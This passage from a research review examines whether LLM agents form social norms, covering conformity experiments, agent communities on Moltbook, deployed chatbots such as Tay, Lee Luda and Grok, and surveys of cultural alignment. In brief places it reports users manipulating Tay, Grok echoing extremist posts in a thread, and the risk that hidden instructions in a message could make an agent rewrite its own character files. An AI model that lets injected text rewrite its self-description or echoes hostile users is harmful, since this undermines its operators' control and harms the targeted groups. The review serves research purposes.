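In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli accept that contamination from training data is a real problem for this kind of research. But when they asked models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, every answer was "one player". A model that followed the textbook advice for two players would stick with its first successful name, so different pairs would settle on different names and the group would never agree. They add that a model following a memorized script wouldn't give in to a committed minority.

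The argument about minorities is not very strong, because a model that had learned from its training data to match its partner would also adopt the name used by a partner that never changed its choice. The collective bias is harder to explain this way. The literature on coordination games gives no reason to prefer M over Q, or one random string over another, and a rule that shortens every agent's list in the same way doesn't favour either name. The critique therefore casts doubt on the claim that agreement arose spontaneously, but it doesn't explain why the agents kept settling on particular names.

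### Following the majority

Agents in the naming game meet one partner at a time. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied what happens when each agent can see everyone's opinion. They repeatedly picked one of 50 agents at random, told it what the others currently thought, and asked which of two opinions it supported. The agents had no memory. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels.

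Nearly all the results fitted one formula. Let *m* be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

P = σ(2β(*m* + *h*))

Here β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* measures its bias towards the first opinion. Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. If the group is evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time, so that opinion tends to win. But if only five of the 50 agents hold it, *m* is −0.8 and an agent chooses it just 6% of the time. That is less than the 10% who already hold it, so the first opinion loses supporters despite the model's bias towards it. With a stronger bias of 0.5, the probability would be 23%, and the first opinion would recover.

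A group can therefore get stuck on an opinion it would not have reached from an even split. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, though the opinion isn't necessarily wrong. This could happen with over 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

They then tested whether a change would last after the agents that caused it had left. To a group of 50 Gemma agents that supported classifying people by gender self-identification, they added 35 agents that always supported classification by biological sex. The group switched to supporting classification by biological sex and kept that position after the 35 had left. When they repeated the test with a group that supported renewable energy, the group went back to renewables after the opposing agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

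The researchers removed only the stubborn agents that had applied the pressure, so this approximates removing a community and checking what remains. The other 50 agents stayed, and each could see the others' opinions. The new opinion survived because the agents kept conforming to one another, much as people can keep up a norm that most of them privately dislike. No agent had internalized it. An agent questioned alone afterwards would have no record of the stubborn agents or of the group's opinion.

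### Arguing about an incinerator

In *Beyond Preset Identities*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents argue, whereas De Marzo and colleagues' agents stated opinions without giving reasons. Thirty GPT-4o agents played residents of a town considering a waste incinerator. On a seven-point scale, the researchers assigned ten agents to favour economic growth (1), ten to favour environmental protection (7) and ten to be neutral (4). In some conditions, a new resident delivered arguments that the researchers had written. The table shows averages over ten runs for five of the seven conditions.

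| Condition | Movement from assigned position | How far neutral agents ended up on the environmental side |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation and no new resident | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Conversation only | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Emotional economic appeal, outside the community | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Same appeal, within the community | 1.11 | 0.19 |
| Rational environmental argument, within the community | 1.30 | 1.70 |

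Neutral agents drifted towards the environmental side in every condition, even without any conversation, and ordinary conversation made no clear difference to how far they moved. GPT-4o's own leanings are the most likely explanation. Researchers who had tested only the condition in the second row could easily have mistaken this drift for social influence.

The appeal for economic growth did have more effect within the community, where agents moved 1.11 points on average instead of 0.66. These figures count movement in either direction, so they don't show that the community made the appeal more persuasive. In separate interviews after the appeal, eight of the ten environmental agents had moved from 7 to 6. They accepted that the town needed jobs, but rated their trust in the new resident at only 3 out of 7. Zhang and colleagues call this selective stance accommodation, in which an agent concedes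 part of an opposing argument but stays on its assigned side.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of argument. Across the four kinds of argument, GPT-4o agents moved between 0.90 and 1.33 points on average, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents at most 0.20, and Llama 3.1 8B agents about 2. However, the researchers had only one set of interviews for each combination of model and argument.

Relationships can also change during a simulation. Zhang and colleagues ran ten agents in a simulated café for 75 steps and staged a confrontation at step 51. A staff member and a tourist who had exchanged no messages before then exchanged 25 from then on, more than any other pair. They kept proposing ways to work together and disagreeing about the details. With a staged confrontation and only one run, it's unclear whether the partnership grew out of the agents' earlier conversations.

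### Ten identical agents

The residents and café customers had roles from the start. In an earlier study, *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) asked whether agents without roles would become different from one another. They placed ten copies of Llama 2 7B on a 50-by-50 grid. The copies differed only in their identifying number and starting position. At each of 100 steps, an agent sent a message to any agents within five squares, updated a written summary of its situation, and chose whether to move.

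The agents' summaries diverged, while messages within a cluster of neighbours became similar. Although the grid was empty, agents began to mention caves, a hill and hidden treasure, and these inventions spread through their clusters. One agent introduced the hashtag "#cooperation", and a neighbour adopted it, as did another agent that joined them later. A program that classified the emotion in each message found mostly joy, but in one pair of agents, joy sometimes fell and fear rose in both at the same time.

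Takata and colleagues also gave the agents a 93-question Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 personality types. Nine of the ten agents had the same type at the start, but the group had five types by the end. The researchers interpret this as personalities emerging through interaction. But the test exaggerates small differences, because scores just above and just below 50% give different types, and some of the agents' initial scores were close to 50%.

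Agents in a control condition couldn't receive messages. They developed fewer types, so communication seems to have added variety. But the most common final type was the same with or without messages, and it differed from the type nearly all the agents had started with. Reading its own growing summary was apparently enough to change an agent's answers. Agents often chose to stay where they were when they could talk, but rarely when they couldn't receive messages, so that habit depended on communication.

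Whether the agents acquired identities depends on what counts as an identity. By step 100, Agent 0's summary described it as part of an alliance of ten looking for treasure, with rotating leaders and regular check-ins. This summary is a self-model stored as text, and other agents helped to write it, as Cooley and Mead would expect. It is also largely fictional, since there was no treasure. Because all ten agents ran on the same weights, everything that distinguished them was in their prompts. Swapping two agents' numbers, positions and summaries would have swapped their personalities, and erasing the summaries would presumably have brought back the original type. The differences were real while the text remained, but no agent internalized them.

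### What a society of copies leaves out

Twenty-four copies of one model share the same training, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a shared norm than agreement among 24 people with different histories. If the copies share a bias, none of them is likely to challenge it. Flint Ashery and colleagues recommend testing groups that mix several models, which would at least let researchers see which model's preferences prevail. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may conform less or recognize more quickly that they are in an experiment.

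The agents' weights stayed fixed in all these experiments, so none could test for socialization. A researcher testing for it would have to train the agents on their own encounters as the simulation ran.

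## Deployed systems: chatbots influenced by users and agents on Moltbook

Companies that release chatbots to the public have much less control over who talks to whom than researchers running a simulated society. Some of these chatbots have repeated the worst of what people wrote. Most of what we know about the causes comes from statements the companies made after they had withdrawn or repaired a product. The companies had an interest in how they explained the failures, and none of them ran an identical chatbot among different users for comparison.

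### Tay, Lee Luda and Grok

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day, after it had posted racist and sexist messages. Two days later, Microsoft's Peter Lee said that some users had coordinated an attack and exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked, but he didn't describe the vulnerability. Microsoft had designed Tay to learn from conversations, but press reports traced many of the worst posts to users who told it to repeat what they said. Those posts aren't evidence that Tay had learned a norm. Because Microsoft took Tay offline, nobody could check whether it would have kept posting such messages among politer users.

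Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot presented as a 20-year-old student, got its faults from its training data. Its developer, Scatter Lab, had trained it on private messages that people had submitted to the company's relationship-analysis app. Scatter Lab released Luda in December 2020 and suspended it about three weeks later, after it had made hostile remarks about lesbians and disabled people, among others, and people had complained about the use of their messages. The company apologized and said the remarks didn't reflect its views. It also compared Luda to a child who had just started talking to people, although Luda had learned its manner of speaking before its release, from people's conversations with one another. Ending Luda's conversations with users could not remove that influence, and Scatter Lab said it would destroy both the model and the database.

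In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI blamed a change to the software around the model. The change, which was active for 16 hours, had restored old instructions for Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. According to xAI, this led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones, when it should have refused. The company removed the instructions and said the underlying model was not at fault. If that is right, users influenced Grok only through its context, and only because the instructions gave their posts so much weight.

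Of the three, only Lee Luda's weights clearly reflected a group's influence. Grok's case shows that a chatbot can adopt the manner of the people around it within hours and lose it as soon as the developer edits a few lines. Neither Lee Luda nor Grok gradually learned what a stable community approved of.

### How Moltbook works

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people can only watch. It resembles Reddit, with communities called submolts and a karma score for each agent. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, report 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found that only 120,811 accounts had posted anything in the first 40 days.

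Each agent has an operator, the person who set it up. Many operators use OpenClaw, a free program that runs an agent continuously on the operator's computer. To join Moltbook, the agent installs a file of instructions from the site. It then regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it by reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Agents have done this every 30 minutes since 5 February.

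OpenClaw also loads several text files whenever the agent wakes. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes three of them, which cover the agent's character, how it appears to others, and a compressed history of what it has done. The default character file, SOUL.md, begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." These files are a self-model stored as text. An agent with permission to edit them can change its own description, and Lewis points out that an outsider could get it to do so by hiding instructions in a message.

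Posting on Moltbook doesn't change a model's weights, so the community can have a lasting effect on an agent only through these files or other stored notes, unless a developer later trains a model on the posts. Agents also differ in how much they could retain, because only some operators let them keep a detailed memory.

### Evidence for shared norms

For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected the activity of 148,335 agents from 27 January to 28 February. To look for norms, they converted each post from the 189 communities with at least 100 posts into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar posts into clusters. A language model then read the ten most typical posts in each cluster and judged whether they showed a clear norm. It judged that 406 of the 861 clusters did, and 130 of the communities (68.8%) had at least one such cluster.

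This shows that posts in many communities follow recognizable patterns, which isn't enough to show that members expect one another to follow them. Some clusters consisted of commands for creating a digital token, written in a fixed format called mbc-20. These commands made up 57.2% of all posts in the collection. Programs can produce thousands of identical commands without any agent caring what the others think. Feng and colleagues used the fixed format to check the language model's judgements and found that it identified token commands almost perfectly, but this doesn't show how well it recognized norms in ordinary conversation.

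The reaction to the token commands is better evidence, because it includes disapproval. Feng and colleagues searched 160 communities unrelated to tokens and found 886 posts discussing the commands, of which 305 were complaints. One complained about a feed that was "90% JSON blobs" (blocks of machine-readable text). Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 communities that discussed the commands after receiving some, and in 30 of the 60 that discussed them without receiving any.

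Agents therefore objected publicly to conduct that spoiled the forum, even in communities where it hadn't occurred. But language models learn from human writing that people dislike spam, so the agents may have had this norm before they joined Moltbook. There is also no sign that the complaints worked. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares two data collections made a week apart and finds that the platform itself had deleted 57,093 posts, most of them about tokens.

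Chen and colleagues describe a norm more specific to the forum. Agents coined the term "LinkedIn Molty" to mock generic, inauthentic posts. This kind of sanction could teach newcomers how to behave, if they noticed it and changed what they wrote.

Feng and colleagues also report that 13.7% of comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% of comments on other posts. The difference may arise because some subjects provoke hostility in everyone who discusses them. If the hostile posts did cause the hostile comments, the influence could have passed entirely through the text in the agents' contexts, as it did with Grok.

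### What happened after upvotes

To test whether approval encouraged agents to post, Feng and colleagues found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated

*r* = posts after the most upvoted one / all posts

If an agent made ten posts and the fourth was the most popular, six posts came after it, so *r* is 0.6. Feng and colleagues interpret values above 0.5 as a sign that the reward increased posting. Among agents with more than five points of karma, the average *r* was about 0.6 for those with the most karma and about 0.35 for those with the least.

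One half is the wrong point of comparison for agents that post rarely. Suppose votes have no effect and the most popular post is equally likely to be an agent's first, second or any later one. With *n* posts, the expected value of *r* is then

(*n* − 1) / 2*n*

This is 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten, and nearly 50% for one with a hundred. Agents with little karma probably tend to have fewer posts, so their *r* would be lower even if no agent responded to votes.

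This doesn't explain values of 60%, but the forum's early popularity might. Chen and colleagues found that the average number of comments per post fell from 31.7 in the first 11 days to 8.3 in the next three days and 1.7 in the week after that. If votes fell similarly, an agent that joined at the start would usually have had its greatest success early and made most of its posts afterwards. Researchers could separate this from an effect of approval by comparing agents that joined on the same day and posted equally often but received different numbers of votes.

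### Drift away from a stated persona

Feng and colleagues also measured how closely agents' posts and comments matched the descriptions in their public profiles. They used the cosine similarity of text embeddings, which is higher when two texts are closer in meaning. For agents active for at least a week, the running average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. Feng and colleagues interpret this drop as a weakening of the agents' personas.

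When they paired posts and comments with the profiles of randomly chosen agents, the median similarity was 0.4907. So on the first day the agents matched their own profiles hardly better than random ones, and by the seventh day slightly worse. Similarity was above 0.698 for 5% of random pairs and for 5.8% of posts paired with their own agent's profile. For comments the figure was 11%, so a profile had some connection with what an agent chose to comment on. But most of the persona that the agents supposedly lost had never been visible in their posts.

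In a separate test of 9,214 agents, 71% matched their profiles less closely after their most upvoted post than before it, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Votes may have drawn agents towards more popular subjects, but the same fall could occur if all agents drifted over time regardless of votes. The token commands could also have contributed, because a line of code resembles almost no agent's profile. If the analysis included these posts, an agent that began issuing them would appear to lose its persona.

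An agent's public profile is also a poor measure of the character that guides its behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62% of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology, often in a short tagline. An agent whose character file makes it terse and sceptical could write that way about every subject on the forum, even if its profile described it only as a helpful assistant.

### Evidence for inertia

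In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They define AI socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction in an AI-only society, beyond any drift that would have happened anyway. They tested for such a change in three ways, using 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents from Moltbook's launch to 8 February.

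They began with agents that had made at least ten posts, split each agent's posts into an earlier and a later half, and averaged the embeddings in each half. The difference between the two averages was generally modest, and it was smaller for agents that posted more. The changes had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the forum's average content as towards it.

The second test concerned votes. Li and colleagues divided an agent's posts into consecutive groups of, for example, ten. Within each group they averaged the embeddings of the top 30% by votes and of the bottom 30%. They then checked whether the next group had moved towards the popular posts and away from the unpopular ones:

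net progress = (change in distance from unpopular posts) − (change in distance from popular posts)

Suppose an agent's posts about debugging do well and its posts about consciousness do badly. If its next ten posts are 0.05 closer to the debugging posts and 0.03 further from the consciousness posts, its net progress is 0.05 + 0.03, or 0.08. A positive result could arise by chance, so Li and colleagues repeated the calculation after shuffling the votes among the posts in each group. The real results were centred on zero and overlapped almost completely with the shuffled ones. Comparing the posts' wording instead of their meaning gave the same result.

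In the third test, Li and colleagues took posts that an agent had commented on and compared each one with the agent's own posts from before and after the comment, for example the 20 on either side. If the discussion had influenced the agent, its later posts should have been more similar to the post it commented on than its earlier ones were. On average they were no more similar, and the results were much the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on.

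These tests are better designed than the count of posts after a popular one, because the last two each have a baseline that preserves changes over time. They don't rule out some influence. The average could be zero even if a few agents learned from votes, especially if others moved the opposite way. The tests also cover only prolific agents. An agent needs 20 posts for the comparison of two groups of ten, and 40 for the comparison of 20 posts before a comment with 20 after, while the average author in the collection had written between seven and eight.

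The votes may also have carried little information. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger collection, 53.9% of posts had no upvotes. If six of an agent's ten posts have no votes, the choice of which three count as the least popular is arbitrary. Even an agent trying to please the forum would then show little net progress.

### Why the two analyses disagree

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Feng and colleagues looked for patterns shared by a community's posts, while Li and colleagues looked for changes in individual agents. A community can have a recognizable pattern without changing any agent if it attracts agents that already post that way. In Feng and colleagues' collection, 85.6% of agents took part in only one community, so there is no way to compare how most of them behaved in different communities.

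The studies measured drift against different baselines. Feng and colleagues compared an agent's posts with its profile, which had little connection with them to begin with, whereas Li and colleagues compared an agent's later posts with its earlier ones. If an agent always wrote about the same few subjects and its profile mentioned none of them, it would seem to have lost its persona in the first analysis and to be stable in the second.

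The groups also analysed different periods. Li and colleagues' data end on 8 February, and they removed any post that appeared more than 1,000 times without variation. Feng and colleagues' data include 9 February, when 356,389 token commands made up 96% of all posts. Part of the change Feng and colleagues observed may therefore come from a wave of automated posting that Li and colleagues' data exclude.

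Human operators make both results harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Ning Li, which used the timing of posts to separate human influence from autonomous activity and found that people had started many of the forum's viral episodes. An operator who sees a post do well might tell the agent to write more like it. The agent would then appear to respond to votes, although its operator was the one learning from them. Outsiders may also have posted from agents' accounts, since a data breach in February exposed about 1.5 million access keys.

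Timing can rule out a person typing each message. The most active agent that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied performed 58,995 actions, typically 0.012 seconds apart. Lewis argues on similar grounds that no human was directly controlling three agents whose posts she examined. But a person can write the script or character file that an automated agent follows, so this evidence doesn't show where an agent's opinions came from.

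On balance, Li and colleagues' account of individual agents is more convincing. Feng and colleagues show that agents complained about unwelcome conduct, but this is compatible with inertia, because agents can express norms they already had without learning any from one another.

Zerhoudi and colleagues are more sceptical and find no evidence that agents enforced community norms. They looked mainly at votes and found only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. They also sorted posts by subject and found that 92.5% of the communities with enough data mixed nearly all subjects, including a chess community that covered everything except chess. This doesn't contradict the finding that 68.8% of communities had recurring patterns, because a community needed only one cluster of similar posts to count. The two groups also looked for disapproval in different places, and an agent that never downvotes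 may still write a post complaining about spam.

### Changes to the platform's instructions

The agents may have ignored reactions to their posts because their instructions didn't tell them to check for any. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 old versions of Moltbook's instruction files from a web archive. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for checking replies to the agent's own posts. Over the whole period, 91.4% of authors never commented in a discussion they had started. Unlike Jean Briggs, who missed her hosts' warnings because she didn't recognize them, many of these agents may never have received the reactions.

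Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared activity before and after six changes to the files. The table shows four of them.

| Date | Change | Activity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first day: 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | Average first-day posts and comments fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | Such posts fell there from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
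| 25 February | Puzzles to solve before a post appears; looser rules on following others | All posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | New checklist, including advice not to post just because time has passed | All posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

These changes are much larger than any the studies found in response to votes, and some occurred almost overnight. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that firm limits and explicit steps in the checklist change what agents do, while general encouragement has little effect. For example, an early file recommended upvoting good posts, but upvoting only became a step in the checklist in March. The share of comments with upvotes then rose slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%.

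The comparisons have no control group, so some of the changes may have had other causes. The number of cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell by 83% after the ban, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posts fell almost as steeply. If the share had stayed the same, cryptocurrency posts would still have fallen to about 4,700 a day. The ban may have had a slower effect, since the share was down to 15% in the week before 25 February, but the share then rebounded to 53%.

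The limits on new agents are also hard to evaluate. First-day posts hardly changed, while first-day comments fell from about 29 per agent to fewer than one, far below the permitted 20. The limit could have caused this if a few agents had previously written most of the comments. But the surge of token commands began the day after the change, and nearly three times as many agents joined in the period after it as in the period before. Many of these new agents may have been programs that only issued commands.

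Even the March checklist doesn't fit the distinction between explicit steps and general encouragement very well. It made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, yet the share of discussions in which the post's author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. The advice not to post without a reason, which sounds like general encouragement, came before the largest fall in posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after this change, so they may not have seen its full effect.

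Still, the files let Moltbook's owners directly change the behavior of thousands of agents at once, which no member of the community can do. If agents change their behavior as soon as the checklist changes, they have not internalized the old behavior, and the norms they follow come from whoever edits the file.

### Varying the persona, the model and the rules

The operator's choices matter too. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, May 2026) describes an experiment that placed 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. One agent kept the default settings and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. For four others, the researchers changed only the character file. They changed the language model for another four, and the rules about autonomy and memory for the last four. All 13 used the same checklist, and each woke about 400 times.

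| What the researchers varied | Average words per post or comment | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 11 | 8 |
| Character file | 9 to 261 | 3 to 33 | 4 to 9 |
| Language model | 96 to 216 | 14 to 20 | 1 to 6 |
| Rules and memory | 66 to 93 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 11 |

The character file had the largest effect on how agents wrote. Oracle, an agent instructed to speak rarely but with certainty, averaged nine words, while Explainer averaged 261. Contrarian used phrases such as "I disagree" and "however" about three times as often as the default agent. These results suggest that a persona can strongly affect an agent on Moltbook even when the agent's public profile does not predict what it posts about.

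The comparison between the character file and the other settings has three limitations. The researchers chose personas that were as different as possible, and milder ones would have produced a smaller range. The prompts that woke the agents with different personas also told them to engage according to their personality, while the prompts for the agents with different models did not mention personality. Finally, there was only one agent for each setting, so we can't tell how much two identical agents would have differed.

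Wilson and colleagues erased the memory of an agent called Ghost after every session, and it joined 11 communities. Sentinel, which had the same level of autonomy but kept its memory, joined only four. They suggest that memory may create a habit of returning to the same places. But the pattern reversed for the two agents with more autonomy, where the one with memory joined eight communities and the one without it joined five. Each condition had only one agent, so both differences could be due to chance.

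Wilson and colleagues didn't vary the community, so their experiment can't show how much it influenced the agents. They also prevented agents from editing their own character files, because earlier reports had described agents whose personas drifted after such edits. This made the comparison cleaner but ruled out the most likely way for a lasting change to occur. To test whether such edits have lasting effects, researchers could let identical copies of an agent edit their files in two communities, then move them all to a third. If the two groups still differed there, and restoring the original files removed the difference, the files would have carried the communities' influence.

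Lewis's case studies suggest that this route is possible. She describes agents that reason about their own architecture and write the results back into their files. Some borrowed ideas from human culture to do so. For instance, they adapted the chains of transmission that Islamic scholars use to authenticate sayings of the Prophet to check whether software or a memory came from a trustworthy source. This is a more substantial change than copying a hashtag from another agent. But case studies of three selected agents can't establish how often it happens. The idea also came from human scholarship, which was probably in the models' training data or supplied by users. The forum may have helped agents find a new use for it and pass it on.

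### Moltbook since its first weeks

Moltbook's growth slowed after its first weeks, when its homepage showed about 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. By late April, according to Wilson and colleagues, it had about 2 million posts, 15 million comments and 200,000 agents verified by their human owners. Many early participants had left by then. Of the agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues had seen act at least five times, 92.7% had been inactive for more than two days when the data ended on 9 March. When agents leave after only a few days, they have little opportunity to learn a community's norms, and few members remain to teach those norms to others.

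Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. The new checklist from that month may matter more for research on socialization, because it includes instructions for agents to read and answer replies to their own posts. Both main analyses used data from before this change. Researchers could repeat Li and colleagues' test of votes with agents that have followed the new checklist for several months, to see whether they ignore feedback even when they receive it. A stronger test would assign upvotes at random, as researchers have done on a website for people, so that neither a post's quality nor its date could explain what the agent wrote next.

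## Surveys of whose values language models express

A language model expresses values before it joins any forum, and a developer may want to know whose values they are. Researchers usually investigate this by giving the model a questionnaire that social scientists have already given to people in many countries. They then compare the model's answers with those from each country to score its cultural alignment with that country.

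### How researchers score cultural alignment

Most studies use the World Values Survey, a series of interviews with samples of the general population around the world. According to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), the survey's seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2021, and interviewers used local languages. Researchers who compare a model released in 2026 with this wave are therefore using opinions that people held five to nine years earlier.

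One item is the statement "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud", with four answers from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The simplest way to score a model is to compare its average answer with a country's. If half the people in one country answer 1 and half answer 4, while in another country half answer 2 and half answer 3, both countries average 2.5, although the first is deeply divided and the second has mild opinions. A model that answered 2 and 3 equally often would match both averages, even though nobody in the first country gives either answer.

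A better score compares the whole distribution of answers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CultureRL*, use one based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P be the shares of people who give each answer, Q the model's shares, and M the distribution halfway between them. Then

score = 1 − ½ KL(P, M) − ½ KL(Q, M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same quantity as growth regret in Brennan and colleagues' model. With base-2 logarithms, the score runs from 0 (no answers in common) to 1 (identical distributions). For the two countries above, M gives each answer 25% and both divergences equal 1, so the score is 0.

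This score has peculiarities too, which the table illustrates by showing how three simple models would score in a country where 40% of people answer 1, 30% answer 2, 20% answer 3 and 10% answer 4, for an average answer of 2.0.

| Model's behaviour | Average answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 2 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Always answers 1, the most popular answer | 1.0 | 60% |
| Picks an answer at random | 2.5 | 96% |

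The model with the right average scores worst, and the model with no information about the country scores best, because the measure penalizes certainty more than lack of information. A score of 80% is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report the score for random answers. The measure also ignores the order of the answers, so it penalizes confusing "strongly agree" with "agree" as much as confusing it with "strongly disagree".

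Some studies instead use a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which has 24 questions about values covering six dimensions, such as individualism. They report the distance between the model's six scores and a country's published scores. Since each published score summarizes a whole country, this method can't detect disagreement within a country.

### Language ability and cultural alignment

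*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether models that are better at a language also answer more like the people who speak it. The study covered three families of models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. The researchers wrote to the model in one of these languages, without naming a country, and asked it to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. Another model then labelled each imagined reply as for or against. They measured alignment as the correlation, across topics, between the share of imagined people in favour and the share of real people in favour.

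Rystrøm and colleagues found no consistent relationship between models' language skills and their alignment. In Google's Gemma family, models with better language skills were better aligned in all four languages, but results for OpenAI's models and AI2's OLMo models were mixed. In an earlier version of the study, which covered six models from Google and OpenAI, OpenAI's more capable models were better aligned in English and worse aligned in Dutch, with no clear effect in Danish or Portuguese. There were only three models per family, so a single unusual model could change these results.

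The earlier version also suggests that the models' main problem was inconsistency. When Rystrøm and colleagues resampled the human survey, the results correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country. The models' answers to different wordings of the same question were less consistent than that, and their consistency predicted alignment better than their language skills did.

The best-aligned models reached a correlation of only about 0.4 with human opinion, while most pairs of countries in the survey correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95. A model that reproduced American opinion would probably have matched Denmark better than any of the tested models did. Some models leaned towards American values. In Dutch, five of the six were closer to the United States than to the Netherlands, although none showed this bias in Portuguese. But this lean explains less of the poor alignment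 than the noise does.

### Agreement within a country

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) measured whether the same people in a country tend to agree with one another across many questions, which the country's distribution of answers doesn't show. It used cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that treats a survey like an exam with no answer key. The method first calculates how strongly each pair of respondents agrees. It then gives a higher "competence" score to people who agree more with everyone else, and estimates the key by averaging the answers, weighted by competence. Someone with a score of 0.9 counts three times as much as someone with 0.3. Competence here means agreement with the majority, so a well-informed dissenter would score low.

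The method also gauges the strength of the consensus by estimating how much of the variation in answers a single shared pattern explains. Pothugunta and Lalor applied it to answers from people in ten countries about 12 areas of life, and separately to 60 sets of answers from language models (ten models, each with six prompts that named the country). The table shows five of the 12 areas. In each cell, the first figure is for five countries with little ethnic diversity, including Japan and Germany, and the second is for five with more, including Malaysia and the United States.

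| Area | Questions on which models and people had the same consensus answer | Strength of the models' consensus minus people's, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80% / 100% | +18 / +17 |
| Corruption | 88% / 80% | +12 / +23 |
| Science and technology | 48% / 36% | +15 / +20 |
| Economic values | 32% / 28% | +8 / +14 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% / 44% | −31 / −3 |

On religion and corruption, the models usually gave the most common human answer but overstated how much people agree on it. On science and economics, the models' answers were similar to one another but mostly differed from people's. On happiness, people in the less diverse countries shared a pattern of answers, but the models' answers had no common pattern.

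Part of the exaggeration may come from the choice of models. Five of the ten were Qwen models, and all ten answered at a setting that removes most randomness, so 60 sets of their answers are much less independent than those of 60 people. The same caution applied to the simulated societies made of copies of one model. Still, a company that used such models instead of a human sample would get the same false impression of agreement.

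A national average can also hide differences between social groups. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) therefore compares models with respondents from 29 European countries and Israel by social background as well as by country. It also raises the problem of measurement invariance, or whether a question measures the same thing everywhere. If people in two countries understand fairness differently, they can give the same answer to a question about it while holding different values.

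### Answers that change with the format

A score is only useful if the model would get roughly the same score on an equivalent questionnaire. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an answer's full text instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, so a trivial change in format could shift answers by more than countries typically differ.

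They found similar effects in a simulated hiring task, where a model compared two versions of a cover letter, for example one rewritten to sound more individualist and one more collectivist. Asking the model for reasons before the rating significantly changed its preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. Having it rate each letter separately also changed three, as did telling it that it was a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager, but the three dimensions were not the same each time. People's answers also depend on how researchers ask a question, but it would be hard to say that a hiring system has a culture if it preferred collectivists only when it had to give reasons.

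Khan and colleagues also tested a widely reported claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Earlier researchers had forced the model to choose which lives to save. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they offered four answers, but when they added a neutral fifth, GPT-4o chose it every time. This undermines the claim that the model has a settled ranking of nationalities, but it doesn't prove that the model is impartial. Developers may have trained it to give the neutral answer when one is available, and a real decision may not include one.

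Researchers also can't assume that a model aligned with a country on one dimension is aligned with it on others. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries using only one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions, and the results matched groupings based on all six hardly better than chance. This held for both the human data and the models' answers. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, as many social scientists do, so that nobody can choose the format that produces the most striking result. They consider survey methods unreliable but not fundamentally invalid, and think they may work in specific circumstances.

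*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that comparing a model with survey statistics is the wrong way to assess cultural alignment, whatever the score. That seems too strong, because a survey can still show that a model's stated opinions are far from those of the people it serves, provided the result holds across several formats.

### Survey answers and conduct

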